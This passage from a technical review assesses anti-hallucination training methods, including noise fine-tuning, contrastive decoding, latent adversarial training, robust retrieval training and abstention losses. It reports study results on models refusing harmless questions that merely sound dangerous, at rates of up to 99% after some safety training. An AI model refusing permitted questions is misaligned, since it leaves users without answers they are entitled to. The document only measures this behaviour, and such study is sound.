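However, FaithEval's documents contain deliberate falsehoods to test whether a model follows the document against its own knowledge. A model that gives the true fact from memory fails, so a successful attack can make an answer more factually accurate. Sharma and colleagues also count a needless abstention as a successful attack. When they had a model classify the failures from attacks through the paid interfaces, about 23% involved abstaining or hedging, and only 11 to 20% contained unsupported or invented content. For models run on the researchers' own machines,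 only 6 to 9% contained such content, partly because several of those attacks searched directly for prompts that make "Unable to answer" more likely. Misreadings and faulty inferences made up much of the rest.

These success rates also describe the worst rewordings a search could find, which ordinary users may never type. A developer could still use such rewordings for adversarial training, but Sharma and colleagues leave that experiment to future work.

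### NoiseFiT and random disturbances

Skipping the search and disturbing the model at random takes less compute. *Noise Augmented Fine Tuning for Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Language Models* (Khadangi, Sartipi and colleagues, 2025) uses this approach in a method called NoiseFiT. Each training step works as follows.

1. The program runs an example through the model once without noise and several times with it. For each layer it divides the average size of the internal values by the average change that the noise makes to them.
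2. It selects a few layers, usually three, where this ratio is highest or lowest.
3. It adds random noise to those layers. The amount depends on a base level that the researchers choose, on how widely the layer's values are spread, and on the model's uncertainty, with more noise where the model is less certain.
4. It computes a loss from the clean run and the noisy runs, and updates the weights.

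The loss has three parts:

$$L=\tfrac12\,\mathrm{CE}(y,p)+\tfrac12\,\mathrm{KL}(p^{\tau}\,\|\,p_1)+0.1\,\mathrm{KL}(p_1\,\|\,p_2)$$

The first is the ordinary cross-entropy loss between the model's noise-free output p and the correct answer y. The second compares the output p₁ of a noisy run with a softened copy of p, written p with a τ, so the noise-free output becomes the target for the noisy one. The third, the consistency loss, compares the outputs of two noisy runs.

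The training set was small and easy. xAI's model Grok 3 wrote its 832 examples and 208 similar test prompts, on subjects such as capitals, inventions and the causes of diseases. Each fine-tuned model answered every test prompt five times, and Grok 3 also marked the answers. The main comparison was with the same fine-tuning without noise. The table gives the overall score in per cent. The averages are calculated from the scores that Khadangi and colleagues list for each noise setting, with four settings for each of the smaller models and thirteen for Mistral.

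| Model (billions of weights) | Before fine-tuning | Without noise | With noise, average | With noise, best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (0.5) | 26.4 | 28.8 | 33.2 | 36.6 |
| Llama 3.2 (1) | 48.6 | 54.0 | 54.3 | 55.8 |
| Gemma 3 (1) | 50.6 | 47.6 | 50.7 | 54.6 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 60.0 | 66.4 | 68.0 | 70.2 |
| Mistral (7) | 70.6 | 77.2 | 76.2 | 78.4 |

Khadangi and colleagues emphasise the last column, but they picked the best settings on the same 208 prompts that produced the scores, which favours settings that did well by chance. Across all models, 15 of the 29 noise settings beat fine-tuning without noise. For Mistral, the largest and most accurate model, only 3 of 13 settings did, and the best was 1.2 points ahead, a difference of two or three prompts. The gain for Qwen is more convincing, since all four settings helped.

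The significance tests compare the noisy models with the model before any fine-tuning. Nearly all find a difference, but plain fine-tuning might have produced one too. The noisy version also adds two loss terms, so comparing it with plain fine-tuning cannot separate the effect of the noise from that of the softened targets or the consistency loss.

Results vary widely by subject. In Mistral's best setting, the score on famous sports players rose from 74.7% without noise to 90.7% with it, and the score on causes of disease rose from 93.3% to 100%, but the score on landmarks fell from 96.4% to 89.1%. On animals, Mistral scored 63.5% before any fine-tuning, 34.1% after plain fine-tuning and 38.8% with noise. Most of that loss came from fine-tuning itself, which made the answers less accurate or at least moved them away from what Grok 3 accepted, and adding noise recovered little of it. The smallest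 Llama model shows the same pattern on sports players. Its score fell from 74.6% to 30.6% after plain fine-tuning and stayed between 26.6% and 32.0% with noise.

On standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which do not measure hallucination directly, many scores changed by less than a percentage point. Mistral's best score with noise on MMLU-Pro, a broad multiple-choice exam, was 30.28%, compared with 30.01% without it. Some side effects were larger. The setting that gave Gemma its best hallucination score also cut its score for following instructions from 37.5% to 29.2%.

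### Training a worse model on purpose

Sheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Regularized Contrastive Decoding with Hard Negative Samples for LLM Hallucination Mitigation*, do use worst-case disturbances, but they apply them to a second model that users never talk to. They fine-tune this model on false answers until it hallucinates readily. At answer time, both models assign probabilities to the next token t, and the program ranks the candidates by

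$$F(t)=\log p(t)-\lambda\log p_{\text{weak}}(t)$$

where p comes from the original model, p_weak from the deliberately bad one, and λ sets the strength of the correction. A token does well if the original model likes it more than the bad model does. To keep absurd tokens from winning merely because the bad model dislikes them, the program considers only tokens that the original model finds reasonably likely.

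One of their examples is the question of when the Rock and Roll Hall of Fame was built in Cleveland. The right answer is 1995, and a common false one is 1986, so the two first differ at the third digit. Suppose, for illustration, that the original model gives 50% to "8" and 40% to "9", the bad model gives them 70% and 20%, and λ is 0.5. The scores are then log 0.5 − 0.5 log 0.7 = −0.51 for "8" and log 0.4 − 0.5 log 0.2 = −0.11 for "9", so the correct digit scores higher.

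The method trains the bad model adversarially. At each step, it computes the small change to the input representations that most increases the loss, then trains the bad model to produce its false answer both with and without that change. The target y in the standard adversarial training formula is therefore deliberately false. This is meant to teach the bad model a wider range of errors than the training examples contain, including errors close to the truth.

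Sheng and colleagues ran their main tests on Llama-2-7B-chat. TruthfulQA contains 817 questions that invite common misconceptions, and the score is the share of questions for which the model gives the correct option the highest probability. In the expert part of FACTOR, the model picks the factual continuation of a text. TriviaQA and Natural Questions require it to write a short answer. All figures are percentages.

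| | TruthfulQA | FACTOR (expert) | TriviaQA | Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model alone | 37.6 | 66.1 | 46.5 | 23.5 |
| Bad model trained without disturbance | 46.3 | 68.6 | 50.9 | 26.2 |
| Bad model trained with random noise | 38.3 | 55.5 | 50.9 | 26.3 |
| Bad model trained with worst-case disturbance | 50.1 | 78.8 | 51.2 | 26.6 |

Using a bad model helps on all four tests. The adversarial term adds 3.7 points on TruthfulQA and 10.2 on FACTOR's expert questions, of which there are only 236, but about 0.3 points on each of the two tests where the model has to recall an answer. It therefore mostly helps the model rank answers that someone else has written. Random noise did worse than no disturbance on the ranking tests, which agrees with Casper and colleagues' finding that worst-case disturbances usually work better than random ones. But when Sheng and colleagues replaced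 their one-step attack with one that improves the disturbance over several steps, the TruthfulQA score fell from 50.1% to 47.4%, so the difficulty of the cases can't be all that matters.

The figures in the bottom row also come from several bad models, because Sheng and colleagues tried three sizes of disturbance and four training sets, then reported the best combination for each benchmark. The smallest disturbance was best for TruthfulQA. The largest was best for the other benchmarks, but it lowered the TruthfulQA score to 40.8%, below the score with no disturbance. A developer has to choose one configuration before knowing what users will ask, and would get worse results than the scores in the table.

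When the model wrote free answers to TruthfulQA, the adversarial term raised the share of truthful answers from 62.9% to 68.1%, as scored by two fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5. The share of refusals stayed at about 23%, so the improvement did not come from declining more often. In the multiple-choice format of TruthfulQA, the adversarial term also improved the scores of larger Llama 2 models, adding 5.0 points at 13 billion weights and 3.7 at 70 billion.

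### Correcting the model from outside

*ARREST* (Dasgupta, Basu and colleagues, 2026) uses "adversarial" in yet another sense. The method trains a small additional network to adjust the language model's internal state at one layer, without changing the language model's weights. A second network, the critic, learns to distinguish the adjusted states from reference states, while the first learns to produce states that the critic misclassifies as reference states. This is the design of generative adversarial networks. The method does not search for inputs on which the language model fails, so it is not adversarial training as defined here.

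The model itself produces the reference states when its prompt contains both the question and the correct answer. The adjusting network therefore learns to move the model's state after reading a question towards the state it would have if it had also read the answer. A second loss term penalises the squared distance between the two states. The method targets facts that the model has stored but does not produce.

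With this adjustment, Llama-2-7B's score rose from 12.6% to 46.7% on TriviaQA and from 13.8% to 47.0% on TruthfulQA. Inference-time intervention, an older method that shifts internal states along fixed directions, achieved much of the same gain, reaching 46.2% and 44.3%. Llama-3.1-8B gained more on TriviaQA, rising from 10.1% to 49.2%, while the best competing method reached 44.2%. But on TruthfulQA it reached only 26.9%, slightly less than the 27.8% achieved by simply having the model reflect on its own answers.

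Sheng and colleagues measured 46.5% on TriviaQA for the chat version of Llama-2-7B with no defence, almost exactly where Dasgupta and colleagues end up. The two studies used different versions of the model and different scoring, so the numbers are not strictly comparable. But the low starting scores suggest that part of the gain may come from getting a model with no chat training to give short, direct answers. This is more likely because the scoring uses BLEURT, a program that rates how similar an answer is to a reference answer and can mark down a true answer for rambling.

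### Latent adversarial training and truthfulness

Latent adversarial training is the clearest case of the min-max method in language models. Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, made it more specific. In the earlier form, the disturbance δ pushes the model away from the right reply y. In theirs, it pushes the model towards a particular bad reply ỹ, and training then restores y:

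$$\delta^{*}=\arg\min_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L\bigl(g(f(x)+\delta),\,\tilde y\bigr),\qquad \min_\theta L\bigl(g(f(x)+\delta^{*}),\,y\bigr)$$

For a harmful request, ỹ is a compliant reply and y is a refusal. The method cut the success rate of an attack that begins Llama-3-8B's reply for it from 48.8% to 6.8%. Sheshadri and colleagues checked for side effects with MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in many subjects, and the model's score fell from 63.8% to 61.3%. MMLU gives no credit for abstaining and does not measure how often the model invents facts in its own writing.

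One could test latent adversarial training directly against factual hallucination by using a true date as y and a plausible false date as ỹ. However, experiments so far have targeted harmful replies, with truthfulness as a secondary measurement.

The best set of such measurements comes from Le, Williams-King and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Personality Alignment*. They applied the method to 66 statements about personality instead of harmful requests. Under disturbance, the model has to agree with statements such as "I choose words with care" and disagree with statements that express malice, flattery or a tendency to hallucinate. They compared the result with ordinary latent adversarial training and with a related method, CAT, that disturbs only the input representations. For Llama-3-8B the scores were:

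| | TruthfulQA, correct option ranked first | TruthfulQA, probability on true options | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 37.0% | 52.4% | 63.0% |
| Latent adversarial training | 33.2% | 56.6% | 61.3% |
| CAT | 43.0% | not given | 60.5% |
| Personality statements | 38.1% | 57.4% | 61.4% |

Ordinary latent adversarial training made the model worse on one TruthfulQA measure and better on the other. The personality version improved both, although the 1.1-point gain in the first column amounts to nine questions out of 817. On Llama 2, it changed both scores by less than a point. CAT's six-point gain is harder to dismiss, and CAT also gained 4.6 points on Llama 2. It is unclear why CAT, which trains a model to refuse harmful requests, would raise its TruthfulQA score. Perhaps training a model to resist manipulation also makes it less likely to accept a misconception built into a question.

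A model trained to deny that it hallucinates may still hallucinate. In *Efficient Safety Alignment of Language Models via Latent Personality Traits*, Merzouk, Smyth and colleagues (2026) cite research in which models' self-reported traits often fail to predict their behaviour. The main version of their method trains the model only to disagree with undesirable statements such as "I insult people". This reduced the success rate of attacks on Qwen3-8B to nearly zero. They used TruthfulQA to check that training had done no harm, and stopped training after 30 steps because performance on ordinary tasks began to decline.

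They also measured needless refusals, because a model that refuses everything states no falsehoods. On harmless questions that merely sound dangerous, Qwen3-8B refused 53% of the time before training, 66% after training on personality statements and 99% after ordinary latent adversarial training. TruthfulQA scores don't reflect these refusals, since its multiple-choice format doesn't let the model refuse. Le and colleagues found refusal rates above 97% for both methods on the same kind of question with Llama 3, so the smaller increase after training on personality statements in the later study may depend on the model or the settings.

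### Consistent but false

A basic objection to training for consistency is that a model can be consistently wrong. Suppose a company was founded in 1978, and a model asked for the date in five different wordings answers 1987 each time. A consistency loss over the five answers is zero, the lowest value it can take, even though every answer is wrong. In a lemma supporting their method, Khadangi and colleagues prove that the loss reaches its minimum exactly when the two outputs it compares are the same, whether or not they are correct.

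The loss can even prefer the worse model. Suppose a second model gives 1978 a probability of 60% in one run and 40% in another, with the rest on 1987. Its consistency loss is

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.6}{0.4}+0.4\ln\frac{0.4}{0.6}\approx 0.08$$

so training pushes this half-informed model to change, while it leaves the confidently wrong one alone. NoiseFiT's ordinary loss term does favour true answers, but only for the facts in its 832 examples. For any other fact, the consistency terms can at best make the model repeat more reliably what it already tends to say.

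The usual reply is that stable falsehoods are less common, and that answers which change between attempts often concern facts the model barely knows. The two-answer check that Kalai and colleagues ran on SimpleQA, described in the previous section, gives a rough test of this, and instability was a good warning sign of error. Without the check, between 28% and 49% of the four models' answers were wrong. Among the answers that the check removed because two attempts disagreed, about two thirds to four fifths would have been wrong.

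The same figures also support the objection. Among the answers that passed the check, 13% were wrong for Gemini 3 Pro, 25% for GPT-5, 29% for Grok 4 and 37% for Claude Opus 4.5. Two thirds of Claude's original errors passed the check. Some of the strongest models of early 2026 gave these false answers consistently, so a consistency loss would have had nothing to correct.

A model whose answers are unstable may still have learned the right one. In Raunak and colleagues' experiment, the system translated the memorised sentences acceptably until someone added a word. Training for consistency could help in such cases. If a model gives the right date three times in five, making it always give its most common answer raises its accuracy on that question from 60% to 100%. But if it gives the right date twice in five and the same wrong date three times, the same training lowers its accuracy from 40%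 to zero. The overall effect depends on how often the model's most common answer is right, which may be why noise training looks better in some subjects than in others.

In both cases the disagreement that a two-answer check relies on disappears. Training for consistency without improving accuracy may therefore make errors harder to detect. Training the model to abstain where its answers disagree would use the same disagreement and avoid this problem.

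### Missing tests

NoiseFiT, Regularized Contrastive Decoding and ARREST all report factual scores on ordinary questions. A defence that uses disturbances in training should also be tested on disturbances it was not trained on, such as rewordings found by a search after training. The work on latent adversarial training includes such attacks, but it counts harmful replies rather than false ones.

Most of the models had between 0.5 and 8 billion weights, which probably affects the results. Calderon and colleagues found that small models store far fewer facts than the strongest models, which fail mainly at recall. A method that steadies recall can help only with facts a model has stored, so weak results on small models do not rule out larger gains on big ones. Mistral's results point the other way, but it is one model with 7 billion weights.

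The scoring is a further weakness. In the NoiseFiT experiment, Grok 3 wrote the questions and reference answers and also marked the replies, so the fine-tuned models could learn its factual errors and earn credit for repeating them. Having people mark a few hundred answers, counting wrong answers and abstentions separately, would take few resources compared with the training.

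## Robust training when the answer is in a supplied document or image

Consistency is a safer training target when the model is given the evidence than when it answers from memory, where training for consistency can entrench a false answer. If a document gives 1978 as a company's founding date, the model should answer 1978 whether or not someone adds a second document about another company.

The most common case is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search program finds passages related to a question and the language model reads them before answering. The search often returns distractors, such as passages on the right subject that lack the answer, and these can mislead the model.

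### Training on the hardest distractor

Fang, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing Noise Robustness of Retrieval-Augmented Language Models with Adaptive Adversarial Training*, applied the min-max formula to retrieved passages. Their method, RAAT, prepares four versions of every training question:

- the correct passage alone
- the correct passage with relevant noise, a passage on the subject that lacks the answer
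- the correct passage with irrelevant noise, a passage retrieved for a different question
- the correct passage with counterfactual noise, a passage in which the researchers replaced the right answer with a wrong one

At each step the program computes the loss on all four versions and treats the one with the highest loss as the hardest. The set of allowed disturbances has only four members, so finding the worst takes no search. The main loss is

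$$L=L_{\max}+0.1\,(L_{\max}-L_{\min})^2$$

If the four losses are 0.2, 0.3, 0.9 and 1.1, this comes to 1.1 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 1.18. The second term discourages the model from adapting to one kind of noise at the expense of the others. The term also shrinks when the lowest loss rises, so it slightly rewards doing worse on the easiest version. Another loss trains the model to recognise which of the four versions it is reading.

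Fang and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B on 4,500 questions and tested it on 3,000 others. The scores are the percentage of answers that exactly match the reference answer.

| Training | Correct passage only | With irrelevant noise | With relevant noise | With counterfactual noise | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 51.8 | 42.9 | 39.7 | 38.4 | 43.2 |
| Correct passage only | 74.0 | 72.7 | 66.3 | 65.4 | 69.6 |
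| All four versions, ordinary loss | 80.2 | 81.2 | 78.3 | 79.2 | 79.7 |
| RAAT | 83.1 | 82.7 | 81.0 | 82.1 | 82.2 |

RAAT's total gain is 39 points. Ordinary fine-tuning on correct passages accounts for 26 of them, and adding distractors to the training examples accounts for another 10. The changes to the loss add 2.5, so most of the benefit comes from the examples.

The counterfactual result needs some caution. The model sees two contradictory passages and isn't told which is right. It can rely on its memory or notice signs of the edit, such as a name that doesn't fit the rest of the passage. After RAAT training, the model's internal states for counterfactual examples were far from those for the other versions, so it may have learned to spot edited text. If so, the training may not help with honest mistakes on web pages, which would carry no such signs.

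### Smaller gains on newer models

Ding, Tao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Robust RAG*, asked whether stronger models still need such methods. They compared an older and a newer model from each of two families, fine-tuning them on four question-answering datasets. At test time each model read the top five passages from a Wikipedia search, whether or not they contained the answer.

Some of the training methods differ only in the passage that accompanies each question. RetRobust, an earlier method, mixes high-ranked, low-ranked and random passages. RAAT and IRM (invariant risk minimisation) change the loss instead. IRM adds a penalty for uneven performance across m retrieval conditions, where R_e is the average loss under condition e:

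$$\sum_{e=1}^{m}R_e+\beta\,\mathrm{Var}(R_1,\dots,R_m)$$

IRM has no inner maximum and is closer to regularisation, although Ding and colleagues call it adversarial. The table gives average exact-match scores in per cent. Ding and colleagues did not report RAAT scores for the Qwen models.

| Training | Llama 2 (7B) | Llama 3 (8B) | Qwen1.5 (7B) | Qwen2.5 (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.2 | 34.8 | 30.0 | 33.0 |
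| Passage containing the answer | 39.3 | 46.0 | 38.7 | 40.8 |
| Top search result | 41.7 | 49.2 | 39.3 | 41.2 |
| Random search result | 41.1 | 48.3 | 39.4 | 40.7 |
| Passage for another question | 39.8 | 45.9 | 38.3 | 39.7 |
| RetRobust | 40.7 | 47.8 | 40.0 | 41.3 |
| RAAT | 40.6 | 44.3 | – | – |
| IRM | 46.7 | 46.9 | 37.7 | 40.6 |

On Llama 2, IRM scored 5.6 points higher than training with a random search result. On Llama 3, training with a random result scored 1.4 points higher than IRM and 4.0 higher than RAAT. The gap between the best and worst of these training methods fell from 7.4 to 4.8 points in the Llama family and from 2.3 to 1.6 in the Qwen family. Ding and colleagues conclude that complex robust training helps weak models substantially but strong ones very little.

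The evidence about strong models is more convincing than the evidence about weak ones. The claimed benefit for weak models depends on IRM's result with Llama 2, since RAAT did no better than a random search result on that model, and IRM came last among the methods on Qwen1.5. One dataset, WebQuestions, also inflates IRM's lead on Llama 2. It has only 278 test questions but counts for a quarter of the average, and IRM led there by 11.5 points, compared with 3 to 5 on the other three datasets. Llama 2 probably scored 2.2% before training because it tends to answer in full sentences, which an exact-match test marks wrong.

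The random passages came from the top 20 search results for the same question, so many were relevant, and they resembled what the model would read in the test. This helps explain their success. Passages retrieved for other questions did worse on all four models.

Ding and colleagues also compared ways of choosing passages on eight models with 0.5 to 72 billion weights. On Natural Questions, the smallest model scored about 3 points higher with passages containing the answer than with random ones, while the largest scored 1 point higher with random passages. But Llama 3 with 70 billion weights scored 1 point higher with passages containing the answer, so size alone does not explain the pattern. Ding and colleagues did not test the adversarial losses on models above 8 billion weights.

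They argue that newer models already have what robust training is meant to teach. Before fine-tuning, Llama 2 gave its wrong answers on one dataset a higher average probability (95.8%) than its right ones (93.8%), while Llama 3 gave its right answers 97.5% and its wrong ones 91.3%. Simple training also carried over to other datasets about as well as IRM did. On one question, models trained by simple and complex methods both attended to the correct document, though a single example is weak evidence.

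The point about confidence is only partly convincing. Training still widened Llama 3's gap in confidence between right and wrong answers, from 6 points to 13 with random passages and 15 with IRM. A wider gap doesn't guarantee good calibration either, since the model still gave its wrong answers an average probability of 81% after IRM training.

### Later tests with distractors

*Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (Liu, Lin and Liu, 2026) supports the view that most of the improvement comes from ordinary fine-tuning, but that some specialised methods add a little. The paper gave Llama-3.1-8B the correct documents mixed with three distractors. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the model's average score from 50.2% to 72.0%, and the paper's own method reached 74.2%.

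Their method changes how fine-tuning adjusts attention scores, which determine how much weight each token gets. To ignore a distractor, the adjustment u has to be strongly negative for its tokens. It also has to be nearly equal for all the useful tokens, or their relative weights change. Liu and colleagues therefore replace u with

$$g(u)=\begin{cases}\max(\xi\tanh u,\;u) & u\ge 0\\ \min(\xi\tanh u,\;u) & u<0\end{cases}$$

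With ξ set to 5, adjustments of 2 and 3 become 4.8 and 5.0, while an adjustment of −1 becomes −3.8. Useful tokens then get almost the same boost, and the distractor scores far lower. Liu and colleagues liken this clamping to regularisation. On Natural Questions, the much simpler change of putting the question before the documents instead of after them raised the ordinary fine-tuned model from 62.6% to 65.7%. The new attention function then added a smaller gain of 1.9 points.

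Distractors in the training examples may matter more for agents that search several times before answering. In *RAGShaper* (2026), removing them cut an agent's average exact-match score from 48.8% to 33.8%. This does not contradict Ding and colleagues, who compared a complex loss with a simple one.

Fine-tuning for another purpose can also make a model worse at using supplied documents. *ChipLingo* (2026) reports this in models trained for chip design. Before that training, irrelevant documents lowered Qwen3-8B's score by only 1.4 points. After it, even correct documents lowered the score by 3.8 points. Once the model was trained further with retrieved documents, correct documents raised its score by 5.1 points. A newer model's initial robustness may therefore need protection during later training.

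Some earlier work recommended adding random passages when the model answers, but *The Powerless Noise* (2026) found that the reported benefit disappears for several modern instruction-tuned models. This practice is different from training on random passages.

### Robust vision encoders and imagined objects

A model that answers questions about pictures has a vision encoder, a network that turns the image into numbers the language model can process. The original adversarial training formula applies to this encoder without the adaptation that text needs. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (Malik, Naseer and Khan, 2026) compared several adversarially trained encoders inside LLaVA, an open model with 7 billion weights.

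FARE and Sim-CLIP start from CLIP, a widely used encoder, and fine-tune it adversarially while keeping its outputs close to the originals. Malik and colleagues instead used an encoder trained adversarially from the start on a very large collection of captioned images. In one version, they also trained the rest of LLaVA on perturbed images.

They tested for hallucination with POPE, a set of questions about whether a given object is in an unaltered picture. One part is called adversarial only because it includes questions about absent objects that often appear with the ones shown. The score is F1, which combines the share of the model's "yes" answers that are right with the share of the objects present that it finds.

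Ordinary CLIP did best, with an average F1 of 86.4%. Malik and colleagues' encoder scored 83.4%, or 84.8% when the rest of the model was also trained adversarially. FARE scored 77.1%, and Sim-CLIP did worst at 74.3%. Malik and colleagues conclude that robust training improves the model's grounding in the image, but the improvement is only over other robust encoders.

F1 also falls when a model overlooks real objects, which is not hallucination. Half of POPE's questions concern objects that are present, so the F1 score F and the accuracy A together determine the share of those objects that the model finds:

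$$r=\frac{F\,(1-A)}{1-F}$$

The remaining errors are "yes" answers about absent objects. For five of the encoders, this gives approximately:

| Encoder | Average F1 | Present objects missed | Absent objects reported as present |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 86.4% | 19% | 6% |
| AdvXL-G | 82.4% | 21% | 13% |
| AdvXL-H | 82.0% | 22% | 13% |
| FARE | 77.1% | 34% | 6% |
| Sim-CLIP | 74.3% | 37% | 6% |

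The FARE and Sim-CLIP encoders made LLaVA miss more real objects but did not make it report more absent ones. The two AdvXL encoders, which had large-scale adversarial training followed by fine-tuning on labelled photographs, have better F1 scores but led the model to report absent objects about twice as often. None of the four robust encoders noticeably reduced reports of absent objects on ordinary pictures.

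The case for a robust encoder is stronger when someone may tamper with the image. Under the strongest attack, the captioning score fell from 100 to 1 for the model with ordinary CLIP and from 92 to 43 for Malik and colleagues' best version. However, the encoder's features have to be robust before LLaVA undergoes adversarial training. When Malik and colleagues trained LLaVA adversarially with ordinary CLIP, its captioning score on clean images dropped from 100 to 55, and it still scored zero under attack.

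Changing the training images can improve accuracy on POPE without any adversarial objective. In *See Different, Think Better* (2025), fine-tuning on varied versions of images raised MiniGPT-4 v2's accuracy by 2.7 to 5.2 points but made the stronger Qwen2-VL slightly worse.

### When the document is false or lacks the answer

A model that is faithful to its documents repeats their mistakes. RAAT's counterfactual tests always included the correct passage alongside the false one, so they do not measure how a model handles a false document on its own. Ding and colleagues acknowledge that adversarial training does not remove the risk from misinformation in the sources. A developer could train the model to favour what it learned in training over the document, but it would then reject true documents about later events.

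Many robust training methods pair a question with its correct answer even when the supplied document does not contain it, which rewards answering without evidence. In *Divide-Then-Align*, Sun, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested models trained with RAAT and RetRobust on questions whose answers were in neither the retrieved passages nor the model's memory, and neither model abstained on any of them.

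RAAT may also make a model rely too much on its documents. In the same tests, it raised the share of right answers from 49.9% to 61.7% when the answer was only in the passages. When the answer was only in the model's memory, the share fell from 85.8% to 76.3%. This comparison somewhat favours the original model, because Sun and colleagues used that model's right answers to decide which facts it remembered.

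Li, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Regime Boundary Alignment for Evidence-Gated Question Answering*, trace the failure to abstain to the loss. They give the model each question with three contexts: the supporting documents (C⁺), the same documents with distractors added (C^±), and the distractors alone (C⁰). If g is the correct answer, a₀ is "Insufficient information" and ℓ is the loss for giving a particular reply, their objective is

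$$\ell(g\mid C^{+})+\ell(g\mid C^{\pm})+0.5\,\ell(a_0\mid C^{0})$$

Without the third term, a model that guesses when the evidence is missing has the same loss as one that abstains. Qwen3-8B trained on only the first two terms got 66.1% of questions right when the documents supported an answer, but it also answered every question when they did not. Adding the third term left its accuracy the same, and it no longer answered any unsupported questions. A model trained this way also withholds true answers that it could give from memory if the documents don't support them, so the method suits uses where every answer needs a source.

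The abstention examples had to resemble the real failures. When Li and colleagues took the distractors from other questions, the model still answered 67% of the unsupported questions, and 99% of those from TriviaQA.

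## Regularisation experiments on forgetting during fine-tuning

Fine-tuning can make a model forget facts it used to recall. The same weights store many facts, so training on a new fact can change the model's answer to a question that isn't in the fine-tuning data. Regularisation is an obvious defence against this.

### How new facts damage old ones

Later work builds on an experiment by Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024) in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* Before any fine-tuning, they asked PaLM 2-S, a mid-sized Google model, short questions such as where a place is or who founded an organisation. They asked each question ten times, each time with a different set of four worked examples. For each attempt, they recorded the model's most probable answer and 16 answers sampled with some randomness. They used these answers to sort the facts into four categories.

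| Category | Most probable answer | Sampled answers | Share of questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly known | Always right | – | 24% |
| Maybe known | Sometimes right | – | 23% |
| Weakly known | Never right | Sometimes right | 17% |
| Unknown | Never right | Never right | 36% |

When asked for the capital of Toledo District, the model sometimes correctly answered Punta Gorda and sometimes answered Belmopan, so that fact counted as maybe known.

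Gekhman and colleagues then fine-tuned copies of the model on datasets of equal size with different shares of unknown facts. The test questions covered other facts, so the model had to answer them from memory. It learned the unknown examples much more slowly than the known ones. When half the examples were unknown, test accuracy was 43.0% at the best stopping point, after five to ten epochs (passes through the data). By then the model had learned most of the known examples but few of the unknown ones. After 50 epochs it had learned both, and accuracy had fallen to 38.8%.

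A simple equation described the pattern across all the mixes:

$$\text{accuracy}=36.9+7.3K-8.3U$$

K is the share of the training set made up of known examples the model has learned so far, and U is the same share for unknown examples. When the training set is half known and half unknown, learning all the unknown examples raises U from 0 to 0.5. The equation then predicts a fall of 4.15 points, close to the 4.2-point fall in the actual run.

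When the training set contained only unknown facts, accuracy even on highly known test questions fell from 95.6% at the best stopping point to 55.8% after 50 epochs. Accuracy also fell on question types absent from the fine-tuning data, although the penalty for U was smaller there, at 3.0 instead of 8.3.

Early stopping made the unknown examples almost harmless, because the model had not yet learned most of them. Filtering them out also worked, and even 50 epochs of training then did little damage. Relabelling them with "I don't know" prevented the late decline too. But filtering can be too strict. Training on highly known facts alone gave a test accuracy of 40.5%, compared with 43.6% for maybe-known facts. Most of the difference came from maybe-known test questions, where the scores were 60.1% and 69.9% respectively.

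Gekhman and colleagues tested only one model, and only on short answers. They point out that early stopping is harder when a developer fine-tunes on many tasks at once, because the best stopping point may differ between tasks.

### Learning new facts with self-distillation

Early stopping and filtering protect old facts by keeping new ones out. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) looked for a way to add new facts without losing old ones. They sorted facts by the same method and kept only the two extreme categories, training on 8,000 highly known facts, which teach the question format, and 8,000 unknown facts. They measured forgetting by the model's accuracy on a separate set of highly known facts held out of training. The questions asked for the country of a place, a capital, or the language or country of origin of a creative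 work.

The main model was Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion weights. Under standard fine-tuning, it learned the question format in the first epoch or two, and accuracy on held-out known facts peaked at 93%. Accuracy then fell to 78% as the model learned the new facts. In a control run without the unknown facts, accuracy finished at 95.8%, so the new facts caused the loss rather than fine-tuning itself.

Kaplan and colleagues' remedy is self-distillation. They first train the model for one epoch on the known facts, then freeze a copy of it, called the teacher. Training continues on all 16,000 facts with the loss

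$$L=L_{\text{task}}+\lambda\,\frac{\tau^2}{|M|}\sum_{j\in M}\mathrm{KL}\bigl(p^{\tau}_{\text{teacher},j}\,\|\,p^{\tau}_{j}\bigr)$$

The first term is the ordinary loss for predicting the next token. The second is the KL penalty from the first section, averaged over the token positions j in the set M, which excludes the padding added to make examples equally long. In training, the penalty is also averaged over the examples in each batch. Kaplan and colleagues set the penalty's weight λ to 1.

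The temperature τ sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the comparison. In these experiments τ is 0.5, which squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to one, so 60% and 40% become 69% and 31%. Unlikely tokens then count for less. The factor τ² adjusts the size of the penalty, which would otherwise change with the temperature.

The model can still learn new facts even though the penalty also applies to the examples that contain them, as a simplified case shows. Suppose there are two possible answers, and the teacher puts all its probability on the wrong one. With λ at 1 and τ at 0.5, the total loss is lowest when the current model gives the right answer a probability of about 63%. The right answer is still the more likely one, though by a smaller margin than without the penalty.

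The results depended on when the teacher was frozen. A teacher frozen before any fine-tuning gave the worst results, because it had not learned the question format and the penalty held the new model back. Teachers frozen after the first epoch had already begun to forget.

### Comparison with other kinds of regularisation

Kaplan and colleagues ran several older methods on the same data, including weight decay and an L2 penalty on the distance from an earlier copy's weights. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) adds to the L2 penalty an estimate F_i of how much each weight matters for an earlier task:

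$$R(\theta)=\sum_i F_i\,(\theta_i-\theta_{0,i})^2$$

F_i is large if small changes to weight i would strongly affect the model's predictions on that task. Estimating it properly would require the pretraining data, so Kaplan and colleagues used a sample of the known facts instead. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes the original weights and trains a small set of additional ones. It adds the product of two narrow matrices to each large weight matrix, which limits the kinds of change training can make.

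The table shows final accuracy. Each of these older methods appears at its best setting, while self-distillation appears at its default setting.

| Training | Held-out known facts | Newly taught facts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard fine-tuning | 78.0% | 94.6% |
| Weight decay | 80.4% | 90.9% |
| L2 towards an earlier copy | 80.9% | 94.9% |
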